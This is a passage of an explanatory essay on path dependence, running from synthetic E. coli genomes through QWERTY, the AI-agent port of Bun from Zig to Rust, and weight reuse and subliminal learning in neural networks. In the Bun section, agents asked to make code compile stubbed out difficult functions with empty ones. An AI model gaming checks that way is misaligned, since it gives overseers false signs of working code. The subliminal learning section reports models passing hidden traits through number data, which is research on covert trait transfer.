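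DNA specifies proteins in three-letter words called codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several synonymous codons. Three codons normally mark the end of a protein. Small molecules called transfer RNAs match most codons to amino acids, and proteins called release factors recognize the stop codons. Nearly all life uses the same assignments.

In 1968 Francis Crick proposed that the genetic code was a "frozen accident". Chance may have settled which amino acids many codons specify, but once organisms had many proteins, changing a codon's meaning would have altered every protein whose gene used it. If a codon occurs 18,000 times and each altered site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the cell, the cell would survive the change about once in 66 million attempts.

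The exceptions support this reasoning. Human mitochondria, the compartments that supply cells with energy, have their own DNA and read one of the usual stop codons as an amino acid. Their DNA specifies only 13 proteins, which means far fewer proteins depended on the codon's old meaning. However, the standard genetic code may also persist partly because it works well, not only because it is hard to change. In computer comparisons, it limits the damage from misread letters better than nearly all randomly generated codes.

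Engineers got around this problem by using synonymous codons. Wimsatt and Schank had listed these among the things that escape entrenchment, because replacing one codon with a synonym leaves the protein the same. Engineers replace every occurrence of a codon with a synonym, delete the molecule that reads the unused codon, and can then give the codon a new meaning. In 2013 researchers used this method to free a stop codon that occurred in 321 places in the *E. coli* genome.

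Codons for amino acids are far more common than stop codons. *Improving the Efficiency and Orthogonality of Genetic Code Expansion* explains that editing so many sites separately would probably introduce unwanted mutations elsewhere, so synthesizing a whole new genome is preferable. In 2019 Fredens and colleagues synthesized the genome of Syn61, an *E. coli* strain that uses 61 codons. They replaced two of the six serine codons and one stop codon. This took over 18,000 codon changes, according to *Engineering Pyrrolysine Systems for Genetic Code Expansion and Reprogramming*.

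The researchers built the new genome from 37 fragments of about 100,000 DNA letters each, as *Trimming the genomic fat* describes. They introduced the fragments in stages into separate strains, producing seven strains with partly synthetic genomes, and then combined the synthetic sections. The finished bacteria grew more slowly than the originals and were slightly longer, as *The Evolution of Life Is a Road Paved with the DNA Quadruplet* reports. Researchers later deleted two transfer RNAs and a release factor from a strain that had evolved further, and used the three freed codons for artificial amino acids.

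In 2025 the same laboratory reported Syn57, which uses 57 codons. It required more than 100,000 codon changes, and its growth suffered considerably more.

*Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* describes a separate project that also aims for 57 codons. Its designers first had to separate overlapping genes, because where two genes share DNA, a synonymous change in one can change an amino acid in the other. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that at an earlier stage, researchers had tested 55 of 87 synthetic segments, and 91% of the essential genes they tested functioned. The other 9% presumably failed because codons do more than specify amino acids. They can also affect how much of a protein a cell makes, in ways that biologists do not fully understand.

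These projects removed codons from the genetic code but did not redesign the rest. Syn61 and Syn57 still build their proteins from the same 20 amino acids, and every codon still in use has its old meaning. A redesign might not bring a large gain anyway. *Refactoring the Genetic Code for Increased Evolvability* used a search algorithm to find new meanings for the seven codons removed in the separate project. The best result increased the variety of amino acids that single-letter mutations can reach by only 7.7%.

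A natural population could in principle have made the same synonymous codon replacements one by one, since most are nearly harmless. But the benefit comes only after the last replacement, and until then random mutations would keep restoring the old codon. The obstacle in this case was evolution's lack of foresight more than its inability to make large jumps.

### Which premises apply to a self-modifying AI

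Jacob warned against applying natural selection to the development of societies or ideas, because "the rules of the game differ at each level". The comparison with AI is safer if one examines each of its premises separately.

The biological account of dependence between parts applies well to AI agents. An agent's tools, file formats and prompts form the kind of network that Wimsatt and Schank describe. An AI can edit all the code that uses a part at the same time, as the engineers did with codons, but it has no list of what depends on each weight in its neural network.

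Testing takes substantial resources for AI systems too, which limits the value of making many changes at once. Suppose one codon replacement in 5,000 causes a serious fault. A genome with 18,000 replacements would contain 3.6 faults on average and have only about a 3% chance of containing none. One of the 37 fragments, with about 490 replacements, would have about a 90% chance of containing none. If a fragment failed, the researchers would also know roughly where to look. An AI that can rewrite its entire scaffold at once may still do better to replace it in sections.

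A failed trial is more informative in software than in biology, because software can produce error messages, while it is hard to tell from a dead cell which change killed it. But evolution can run many more trials. A coding agent that runs a long set of tests on every version cannot try millions of versions, let alone match the trillions of cells in the citrate replays, so it has to make better guesses. If its guesses are poor, it may keep an inferior design that evolution would have replaced.

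A self-improving AI need not share evolution's lack of foresight, since it can plan a sequence of changes. Whether planning helps depends on whether the acceptance rule tests those changes separately or together. Suppose an agent knows of a better design that is ten edits away, and the first nine edits lower its score. If the rule tests each edit separately and rejects any decline, the agent is stuck with the old design, much as the receptor was. If the agent can make all ten edits in a copy and submit them together, the temporary decline does not block the change. A rule that accepts only improvements can be stricter than natural selection, which let two badly impaired programs survive long enough for one of them to produce EQU.

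For the same reason, not every intermediate version of an AI has to survive. The system can also store old versions and branch from them later, as some software agents do. The bacteria in Lenski's experiment couldn't do this; only the researchers could go back to the frozen samples. But adding later improvements to an old version may cause the same kind of incompatibility that kept the receptor from reverting.

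Some AI systems are in a position closer to an organism's. If other programs constantly depend on a system while it changes, each intermediate version in use must work. The system must then change in steps that are each safe on their own, or run the old and new designs side by side until the new one is ready.

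## When engineers patch old systems and when they rebuild them

Railways and software firms must keep their systems running while they change them, and often keep a design long after the reasons for it have gone. Economists have a theory of how this happens. Programmers have argued for decades over whether to patch an old program or write a new one. In May 2026, AI agents rewrote a widely used program in 11 days, which changes part of that argument.

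### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled a market with two technologies, A and B, that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys once. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but they also take account of how many people have already bought each. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a buyer who prefers B will buy A anyway when

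A's lead over B > preference for B / benefit per adopter.

If the preference is worth 4 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, the threshold is 4/0.5 = 8. Once A is nine adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow.

If the preferences are equally strong on both sides, B can win in the same way, and chance decides which one does. If the two start level, one of them takes an average of 81 buyers to get nine ahead, assuming that buyers follow their own taste when both technologies offer them the same payoff. A head start of only three adopters gives A a two-thirds chance of winning. When A is 100 adopters ahead, a buyer who prefers B still gets 46 more from A, so small incentives have no effect and a subsidy for B would have to exceed 46 to change his mind.

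Neither technology is worse in this version, since each suits half the buyers. In Arthur's second version all buyers are alike, and the first one would get 10 from A and only 4 from B. Each adoption of A adds 0.1 to its value, while each adoption of B would add 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B because A is always the better choice for the next buyer. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

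### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop his typewriter's type bars from jamming. The machine soon went out of use, but the arrangement stayed. Puffert's *Path Dependence* summarizes Paul David's 1985 explanation. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find trained typists, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The Dvorak keyboard, which appeared in the 1930s and was supposed to be much faster, never gained more than a small following.

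Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's large advantage came from dubious experiments. They cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2–6% at most. The US General Services Administration compared Dvorak typists with a carefully selected control group and concluded that retraining typists made no sense, according to an article preserved on Yarchive, a collection of old internet discussions. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman has since estimated that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

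With any of these figures, staying with QWERTY may be reasonable for someone who already uses it. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and then saves 4% of typing time. The typist breaks even after 2,500 hours of typing, which is ten years at an hour per working day.

Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that past choices persist in durable things, but disputes that this leaves people stuck with choices that no longer suit them. Liebowitz and Margolis were partly arguing about a different question from David. Puffert points out that they never addressed David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY win, and that David had not claimed anyone could profitably switch back. The QWERTY case therefore gives modest support to path dependence and very little to the idea that the market is making an expensive mistake.

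### What is missing inside a single system

QWERTY persists in large part because many separate people would have to switch. Typists, employers and teachers each wait for the others to change, and every typist must learn the new layout. A single AI system that changes the format of its own notes doesn't have to wait for anyone else, and it can convert all its tools in one operation.

A self-modifying system could also plan in a way that Arthur's buyers cannot. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1995 that the owner of technology B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money once B had improved. The system is in much the same position, because it makes the early sacrifice and gets the later benefit. With the figures from Arthur's second version, B gives a higher total than A if the system uses it more than 61 times. However, planning this way requires advance information that B will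 improve faster, and Puffert replied to Liebowitz and Margolis that people usually lack this information when the choice is still open. A system whose acceptance rule compares only current scores would choose A every time, even with this information.

David listed three conditions for lock-in: parts that have to fit one another, a technique that becomes more useful as more people use it, and investments that are hard to reverse. A single system can have interdependent parts and hard-to-reverse investments. It would lack most of the benefit of wide use, although it would still get better at using whatever it used most.

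Old equipment can be harder to replace when it has many owners, as Britain's coal wagons were. One historian, cited by Puffert, estimated that replacing the small, antiquated wagons and the equipment around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, so the railways would have had to compensate them, and the savings would have been small until most of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalized the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. Track width has been harder to change because every wheel has to fit it. Spain still has its own width because converting to the one most of Europe uses would cost an estimated $5 billion.

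Network effects also apply whenever an AI system shares a format with its users or with other programs. The system may also depend on popular technologies in a less obvious way, since a language model learns programming from code people have already written and presumably writes the most common languages best.

### What old code contains

Arthur thought the most common kind of lock-in was simpler than either version of his model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, users and equipment adapt to it, and then the conditions change. One of his examples was FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s.

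The computer scientist Meir Lehman described a similar process within individual programs. In the 1970s he studied the release histories of large programs, starting with IBM's operating system OS/360, and used them to derive what he called laws of software evolution. One law is that a program in real use becomes steadily less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Another is that these adaptations make the program more complex unless someone does extra work to keep the complexity down. Hanson's account of software rot resembles this second law but leaves out the possibility of that extra work, which Lemire's example of the well-kept Linux kernel seems to illustrate.

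*Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his blog Joel on Software, argues that programmers should almost never rewrite a system from scratch, even when its growing complexity tempts them to. Its main example is the web browser company Netscape, which did so and went almost three years without a major release while its market share collapsed.

Spolsky thought programmers underestimate old code because reading code is harder than writing it. When a function that only has to open a window runs to two pages, he argued, the extra lines that programmers take for clutter are bug fixes. One might handle low memory, and another a user who pulls out a floppy disk at the wrong moment. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, though the fix may be only a couple of characters long, and often the code is the only record of it. If a program contains 1,000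 such fixes and its tests cover 95% of them, a rewrite from scratch could bring back 50 bugs that stay hidden until users run into them.

These are the forgotten functions in the replacement test. Spolsky also counted a harm the test leaves out, which is that competitors get ahead while the team writes the new version and can do little to improve the old one. Microsoft once started rewriting Word from scratch and gave up, but it lost only money because it had kept working on the old version.

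Spolsky recommended moving and tidying the existing code in careful steps. The programmer Rob Landley mostly agreed in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"* (2007), but added that Linux kernel developers do rewrite old code and tend to do it by evolving it into the new code.

Spolsky picked his examples because they had gone badly, so they can't show how often rewrites fail. Netscape was also competing with a browser that Microsoft gave away with Windows, and its rewritten code later became the basis of Firefox. His account of where the knowledge in old code comes from is more convincing than his rule about never rewriting from scratch.

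### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running, testing and packaging software written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, using the programming language Zig, and by 2026 Bun had over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun kept leaking memory because its code never released it, or crashing because its code released it twice. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes.

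In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains why he had not switched from Zig to Rust earlier. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and he estimated that three engineers would need about a year to port them by hand, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. He would never have done that, and the realistic alternative was to keep patching, so Bun had become locked into Zig.

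Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner tried the port with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Other instances of Claude then went through the code to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner used as many as 64 instances to port all 1,448 files.

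One instance translated a file and two more looked for faults in the translation. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth instance made the corrections. Sumner watched the process and compared parts of the code with the original. He often had to intervene, mostly by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing their code. At first the agents overwrote each other's work, and later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones.

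The compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the first draft. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600, but Sumner repeats the higher figure and shows it in his log.) The agents fixed the errors and then worked through Bun's tests until all passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, 11 days after starting. At list prices, the computing would have cost around $165,000.

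Porting Bun by hand would have cost $750,000 if an engineer costs $250,000 a year, which is a guess. On that estimate, the price fell by a factor of four or five, and the time fell by a factor of more than 30. Judging by Sumner's reasons for not porting Bun earlier, the time saved mattered more.

### What the port kept

The agents translated Bun from Zig to Rust and kept nearly everything else. Sumner asked for code that looked like a line-by-line machine translation of the Zig, with the same architecture and features, and left cleanup for later. Bun also kept its large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that executes JavaScript. About 4% of the new Rust code is in blocks where the compiler's usual guarantees do not apply, partly because of those libraries and partly because the code still follows the Zig version's structure.

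This kind of port largely avoids Spolsky's objection. An agent that translates a two-page function line by line also translates its bug fixes, even those nobody remembers the reason for. The recoding of the *E. coli* genome with synonymous codons was similar. Sumner ignored the advice to go in small steps because he thought mixing two languages would require a lot of temporary code. He still kept much closer to the old design than most people who start again.

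The tests mattered at least as much as the model. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could check the Rust version unchanged. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million separate checks. According to Sumner, the agents did not skip or delete any tests. The developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the tests' independence from the programming language allowed agents to automate so much of the work. Bun's team had, in effect, done much of the revalidation work years earlier by writing the tests. A firm with an equally old program and few tests could buy the same translation for a similar price but would have much less reason to trust it.

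### What broke, and what has happened since

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one, or about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. All of them had been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, a line of Zig both carried out a step and checked that it had succeeded. The matching Rust instruction is left out of the version that users run, so the step was left out too. Developers' own builds kept the line, so everything worked for them. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. The lower limit also exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Spolsky's argument would predict these failures, although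 he would probably have expected far more of them. More may surface, since a lost fix for a rare problem shows up only when the problem recurs.

The new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. After building the same project 2,000 times in one process, the old version had used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The new version was also 2–5% faster in his tests. Some of the improvement comes from work the team did after the port rather than from the change of language.

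Most of what is known about the port comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He says Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) provides independent evidence for that claim, having found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy on his own computer. On 19 July, Willison also noted that Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, was still available only as a preview.

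The Pragmatic Engineer reports that drafting the Rust code took about two days. Getting it to compile and pass the tests took most of the next nine. After the merge, Bun went through 11 rounds of security review, and a program fed it unusual inputs around the clock. Nine weeks later, the general release still wasn't out. Releases can be late for many reasons, but this looks like the case in the replacement test where building takes little effort and checking takes most of it. Much of the difficulty is that people have to review a million new lines.

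### Building with no old version to copy

Public reports of failed AI rewrites are scarce, but this is only weak evidence that the rewrites rarely fail. Sumner did not initially expect the port to work, and he might never have written about it if it had failed.

The nearest thing to a failure is FastRender, a web browser engine that the software company Cursor had AI agents build from scratch. Garner (2026) reports in *What outlasts the code* that 2,000 agents produced three million lines of Rust without a coordinating design. The result was three times the size of Servo, an existing browser engine, but had a fraction of its functions, and 88% of FastRender's automated test runs failed. These figures need some caution because Garner is repeating other people's findings and his firm sells help with software design. Unlike the agents that ported Bun, those that built FastRender had no working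 program to copy. This probably explains much of the difference in results, though the projects differed in other ways too. If so, AI has made it much easier to move an old design into a new programming language than to come up with a better design.

Garner compares firms that adopt AI to the factories that first adopted electricity. Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the tall buildings and the belts that had carried power from the engine to each machine. Productivity hardly improved until about four decades later, when they built single-storey factories with a motor on each machine. By this comparison, the Bun port resembles the early electric factories because it changed the underlying technology but kept the existing design.

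Some programs are rebuilt. OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, grew to 400,000 lines of code, and one developer who tried to make it secure found its basic design choices too deeply embedded to patch. He rewrote the core in 500 lines as a separate program, NanoClaw. By then tens of thousands of other systems had copied OpenClaw's design, including the way it trusted anything that connected to it, and his rewrite did not change them.

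### Whether AI makes old approaches harder to leave

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that accidents of history have left scientists with methods that are good but not the best possible, and that AI could strengthen this lock-in. Most scientists use AI to work faster within their present methods. This makes those methods more productive, so scientists give up more by abandoning them for something untried.

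The same reasoning applies to software. In the following example, with invented numbers, an old system and a possible replacement each produce a fixed amount per year for ten years.

| Case | Old, per year | New, per year | Gain over ten years | Cost of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 12 | 20 | 15 | Switch |
| AI improves only the old system | 11 | 12 | 10 | 15 | Stay |
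| AI improves both by 10% | 11 | 13.2 | 22 | 15 | Switch |
| AI improves only the old system but makes switching cheaper | 11 | 12 | 10 | 5 | Switch |

Mabrok's conclusion follows if AI helps the established approach more than its rivals and does little to make switching easier. He gives reasons to expect the first, but he doesn't test or measure either. He also offers a counterargument, that AI systems might take abandoned approaches more seriously than human experts do, because they have no careers or funding to protect and their training data includes many of those approaches.

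Bun fits the last row better than the second, since AI made it practical to leave a language that Sumner had thought he was stuck with. The agents now also make the Rust version easier to keep. When the automatic testing finds a bug, it sends it to Claude, which writes a fix for a person to review. If Sumner had set up something similar for the Zig version a year earlier, he would have had less reason to replace it.

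## Whether trained networks are continued or retrained from scratch

The agents that ported Bun could read the old program one function at a time and rewrite each one in another language. Nobody can do this with a neural network's weights. Developers who redesign a network have to either convert its weights without knowing what most of them do, or discard them and pay for training again.

### Why weights are harder to move than code

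Unlike most functions in a program, an ability in a neural network has no name, place in a file or list of callers. It depends on a great many weights, most of which also contribute to other abilities. A single weight only sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another, so copying it into a network whose units have learned different things doesn't transfer any of the ability.

Developers therefore can't look up what a weight is for. If they delete a group of weights, they may damage abilities that seem unrelated. They can detect the damage only by testing the network, because they have no equivalent of the Rust compiler, which reported such damage for Bun.

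### Surgery on OpenAI Five

In 2018 and 2019 OpenAI carried the weights of one network, OpenAI Five, through repeated redesigns. The network played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned by playing against current and older copies of itself. Meanwhile the developers kept changing the network and its inputs, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules, with an important change about every two weeks. A new network needed about two months of training to become a very strong player, so it would have been out of date before it was ready.

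The developers converted the weights instead, which they called surgery. Their rule was that the new network should play as well as the old one and, where possible, give exactly the same output. To widen a layer from 100 units to 150, for example, they would give the 50 new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The new units then have no effect on the next layer, so the network plays as before. When training resumes, it changes the zero weights wherever a new unit turns out to be useful.

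This did not always work exactly. In August 2018 the developers doubled the main layer from 2,048 units to 4,096, which took the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. Because that layer feeds its output back into itself, random weights on the new units would have disturbed the old ones, while zero weights would have left the new units permanently identical to one another. The developers used small random values, the largest that did not noticeably weaken the network's play. They also had to convert the older copies of the network that served as opponents.

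Surgery worked much better for adding parts than for removing them. Most removals would have changed the network's output, so the developers kept some obsolete inputs and held them at a constant value.

Weights left over from an abandoned experiment made the network play worse. The developers had briefly varied how far each hero worked for the team's reward rather than only its own, and used 128 weights to give the network the current setting. They left these weights in place when they dropped the experiment because, in principle, other weights could compensate for their effect. Later, while investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that setting all 128 to zero made the network win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it also rewarded things other than winning, such as collecting resources,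 and the total reward was about the same either way.

### Five and Rerun compared

After retiring Five, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, on the final version of the game, starting from random weights. The table gives computing in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations per second for one day) and covers only the computing that adjusted the weights, which was about 30% of the cost.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
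|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 months, including 180 days of training | About 2 months |
| Computing | 770 by the championship match, 820 in all | 150 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Results | Beat the world champions 2–0; won 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Won over 98% of games against the final version of Five |

Berner and colleagues estimate that without surgery, 20 restarts of two months each would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. If each restart had used as much compute as Rerun, together they would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times what Five used. The actual saving was smaller, because the developers would have made fewer changes without surgery. Surgery also meant they always had a strong player, so they could test features that only matter in skilled play, and it let them move to a new version of the game eight days before the match against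 the champions.

OpenAI Five, which was continued from old weights, ended up a weaker player than Rerun, which was trained from scratch. Five levelled off, while Rerun overtook it with about a fifth of the compute and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. The old weights may not be the only reason, since Five had also been through months of changing rules and experimental training settings.

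Rerun inherited the first run's final code, architecture and reward function, and its schedule of training settings drew on lessons from that run, so OpenAI could not have trained Rerun first. In hindsight, it looks sensible that the company carried the weights along while the design was changing and retrained once, after the design had settled. This took about 970 petaflop/s-days in all.

Rerun also showed that the order in which Five had learned things mattered. The Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. Five learned to play with it without obvious trouble. When the developers made every item available from the start, the Rapier could make the new network's play decline, and in a repeat without the item the network kept improving. Five had received the Rapier only after its heroes were already working entirely for the team's reward. The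 developers suspect this protected it, but they did not test the explanation.

### Warm starts and loss of plasticity

Other experiments from the same period suggest that starting from old weights can itself make a network less accurate on new data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a standard set of photographs and then on the whole set. They compared this "warm-started" network with one trained on the whole set from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but on new images the warm-started network was right 51.7% of the time and the fresh one 56.2%. With a different training algorithm, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%.

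Some training settings closed the gap, but with those settings the warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one. Its final weights also bore little resemblance to its starting weights, so it had in effect been retrained from scratch.

Ash and Adams got better results by multiplying every old weight by a number below 1 and adding a little random noise. The network could then learn from the new data faster than one trained from scratch, without losing accuracy. In simple networks, shrinking all the weights doesn't change the preferred answer to each question and only makes the network less confident.

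In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) studied much longer training histories. They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% on an early one to 77% on the last, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. This decline in the ability to learn new things is called loss of plasticity. It differs from the better-known catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before.

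In the later journal version, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, and continued to train on the old ones. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The researchers prevented the loss by continually resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values while keeping the rest of the network.

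These results are old by the standards of the field and come from small image classifiers. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in language models.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters. They repeatedly trained each model on a cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how efficiently it learned. Training on the other languages initially helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters.

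If *P* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, their results roughly fit

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269.

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. The first figure is close to a 2025 finding by Springer and colleagues that one-billion-parameter models did worse in later fine-tuning once their initial training had passed 2 trillion tokens.

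The formula would give about 80 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters, but such a model is over 300 times the size of any the researchers tested. They describe the effect as relatively small and did not find its cause. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive, but the number of such units did not reliably track the decline in other models. Three small models declined in much the same way when trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language did not cause the decline.

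### Why a burdened network may still be worth keeping

Loss of plasticity does not by itself justify retraining from scratch. *FIRE* (2026) reports an experiment on language models that had lost some plasticity during a first phase of training. Models that were fully reset before the second phase did worse than models that continued training without a reset, although the gap narrowed as the first phase grew longer. A full reset restores the ability to learn but erases everything the network knew, and the second phase was too short to make up for that.

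Continued training can also beat retraining when the developers still have the old data. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that continued training can match the accuracy of a fresh network in half the time. Its experiments combined several methods that Ash and Adams had not considered together, including ways to counter loss of plasticity and better data selection. In a repeat of the warm-start test, *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that penalizing large weights was enough for most small networks but not for a larger one. Shrinking the weights or resetting the last layer worked better for the larger network.

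A developer can therefore keep the weights in a weakened form, rather than keeping them unchanged or discarding them. How much to weaken them depends on the size of the network and how much training remains.

The same is true when the new network is larger than the old one. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, placed a small model's weights inside a bigger model, multiplied them by 0.4, filled the remaining space with zeros and added noise everywhere. Unlike OpenAI's surgery, this does not preserve what the small model could do, but it gave better final results than a well-known method that does. Preserving every old response matters if the network must keep working throughout the change, as Five's developers needed, but it can make the final result worse.

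Mallik and colleagues also found that reusing a smaller model's weights gave the most reliable savings when the number of parameters doubled. Beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch was just as fast or faster. The advantage of reuse was greatest with fewer than 20 training tokens per parameter and shrank as training went on. The models that Springer and colleagues studied were trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, and after that much training, having started from a smaller model would probably make little difference.

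### Traits that pass through training data

A network trained from scratch can still inherit traits from an older network that generated some of its training data. Most of this inheritance is unsurprising, since a network trained on another's answers will pick up facts and style from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes chose cats. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. A likely reason is that two copies of a network share the same accidental connections between number patterns and animals, so a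 change that makes a number pattern more likely also makes the connected animal more likely. A network with different starting weights would have different connections.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA adapts a model by freezing its original weights and training a small correction, whose "rank" limits how complicated it can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, a rank-8 correction needs 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

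The researchers trained student models on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% with a rank-32 correction, but in 1.2% with rank 1 and 10.3% with rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights.

It also depended on the model's standing instructions, which began by identifying it as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers left these instructions out of the test, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when they applied the correction only where the word "Qwen" appeared, but it vanished when they applied the correction everywhere else. A narrow, recently added behavior can evidently be easier to find than an ability that a network acquired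 in its main training.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on traits. Their explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service adjusts them. If subliminal learning does require a shared base model, a developer could prevent it by training the successor from new random weights, even on data from its predecessor. The successor would still learn from that data by ordinary imitation.

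### Foundational imprints

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests more broadly that early decisions about training data, safety training and company policy leave "foundational imprints" in later models, and that these "may be transmitted to successor systems". His examples include Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions and Grok, which its owner has promoted as "anti-woke".

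These examples show that developers and governments influence the models they control, but not that any trait passed from one model to its successor. If every new model from a Chinese company refuses the same questions, the company may be training each one from scratch under the same law, and the refusals would then come from the law rather than from the earlier model. Better evidence of inheritance would be an old behavior that persisted after a developer changed both its policy and its data.

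Jedlička offers the idea in a critique of AI risk forecasts, without experimental support. Warm starts do show that early training can have lasting effects on a network that keeps its weights, but it is much less certain whether a company's early choices still have an effect once those weights are discarded.

### What new frontier models start from

Developers commonly train new networks from scratch. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another on both the old and new data, even though this can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Mallik and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial developers still rarely grow large models from smaller ones, despite years of research on how to do it. They attribute this to complicated methods, unclear limits on growth and the effort of finding new training settings.

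Neither statement shows what any particular 2026 model started from. A new version number does not show this either, since a developer could give it to a new network or to the old one after more training. When a developer publishes neither the weights nor an account of the training, outsiders can mostly only guess. Subliminal learning might serve as a rough test of ancestry if it really requires a shared base model, but a negative result would be weak evidence against shared ancestry, because the transfer often fails even between copies of the same model.

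Designs are easier to trace than weights. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, dates from 2017. The original version normalized its signals, or rescaled them to a standard range, after each processing step. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say modern models commonly normalize before each step instead, citing examples from 2019 to 2025. In their own experiments, they reused the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) from Alibaba's Qwen3. Training settings carry over too. Mallik and colleagues found the best settings for a small network, used a formula to adjust them for larger ones, and came close to the results of a full search.

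Language model developers seem to keep the architecture with modest changes but train new weights, because the human text is still available to train on. OpenAI Five learned entirely from its own games, so its developers had a much stronger reason to keep its weights.

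## Experiments in which coding agents modify themselves

Unlike a network's weights, a scaffold is ordinary code, so people can read what a self-modifying agent changed in each version. Several groups have published histories of these changes since 2025. Some also ran the same agent under different rules for choosing which version to build on, a fairly direct test of how much those rules matter.

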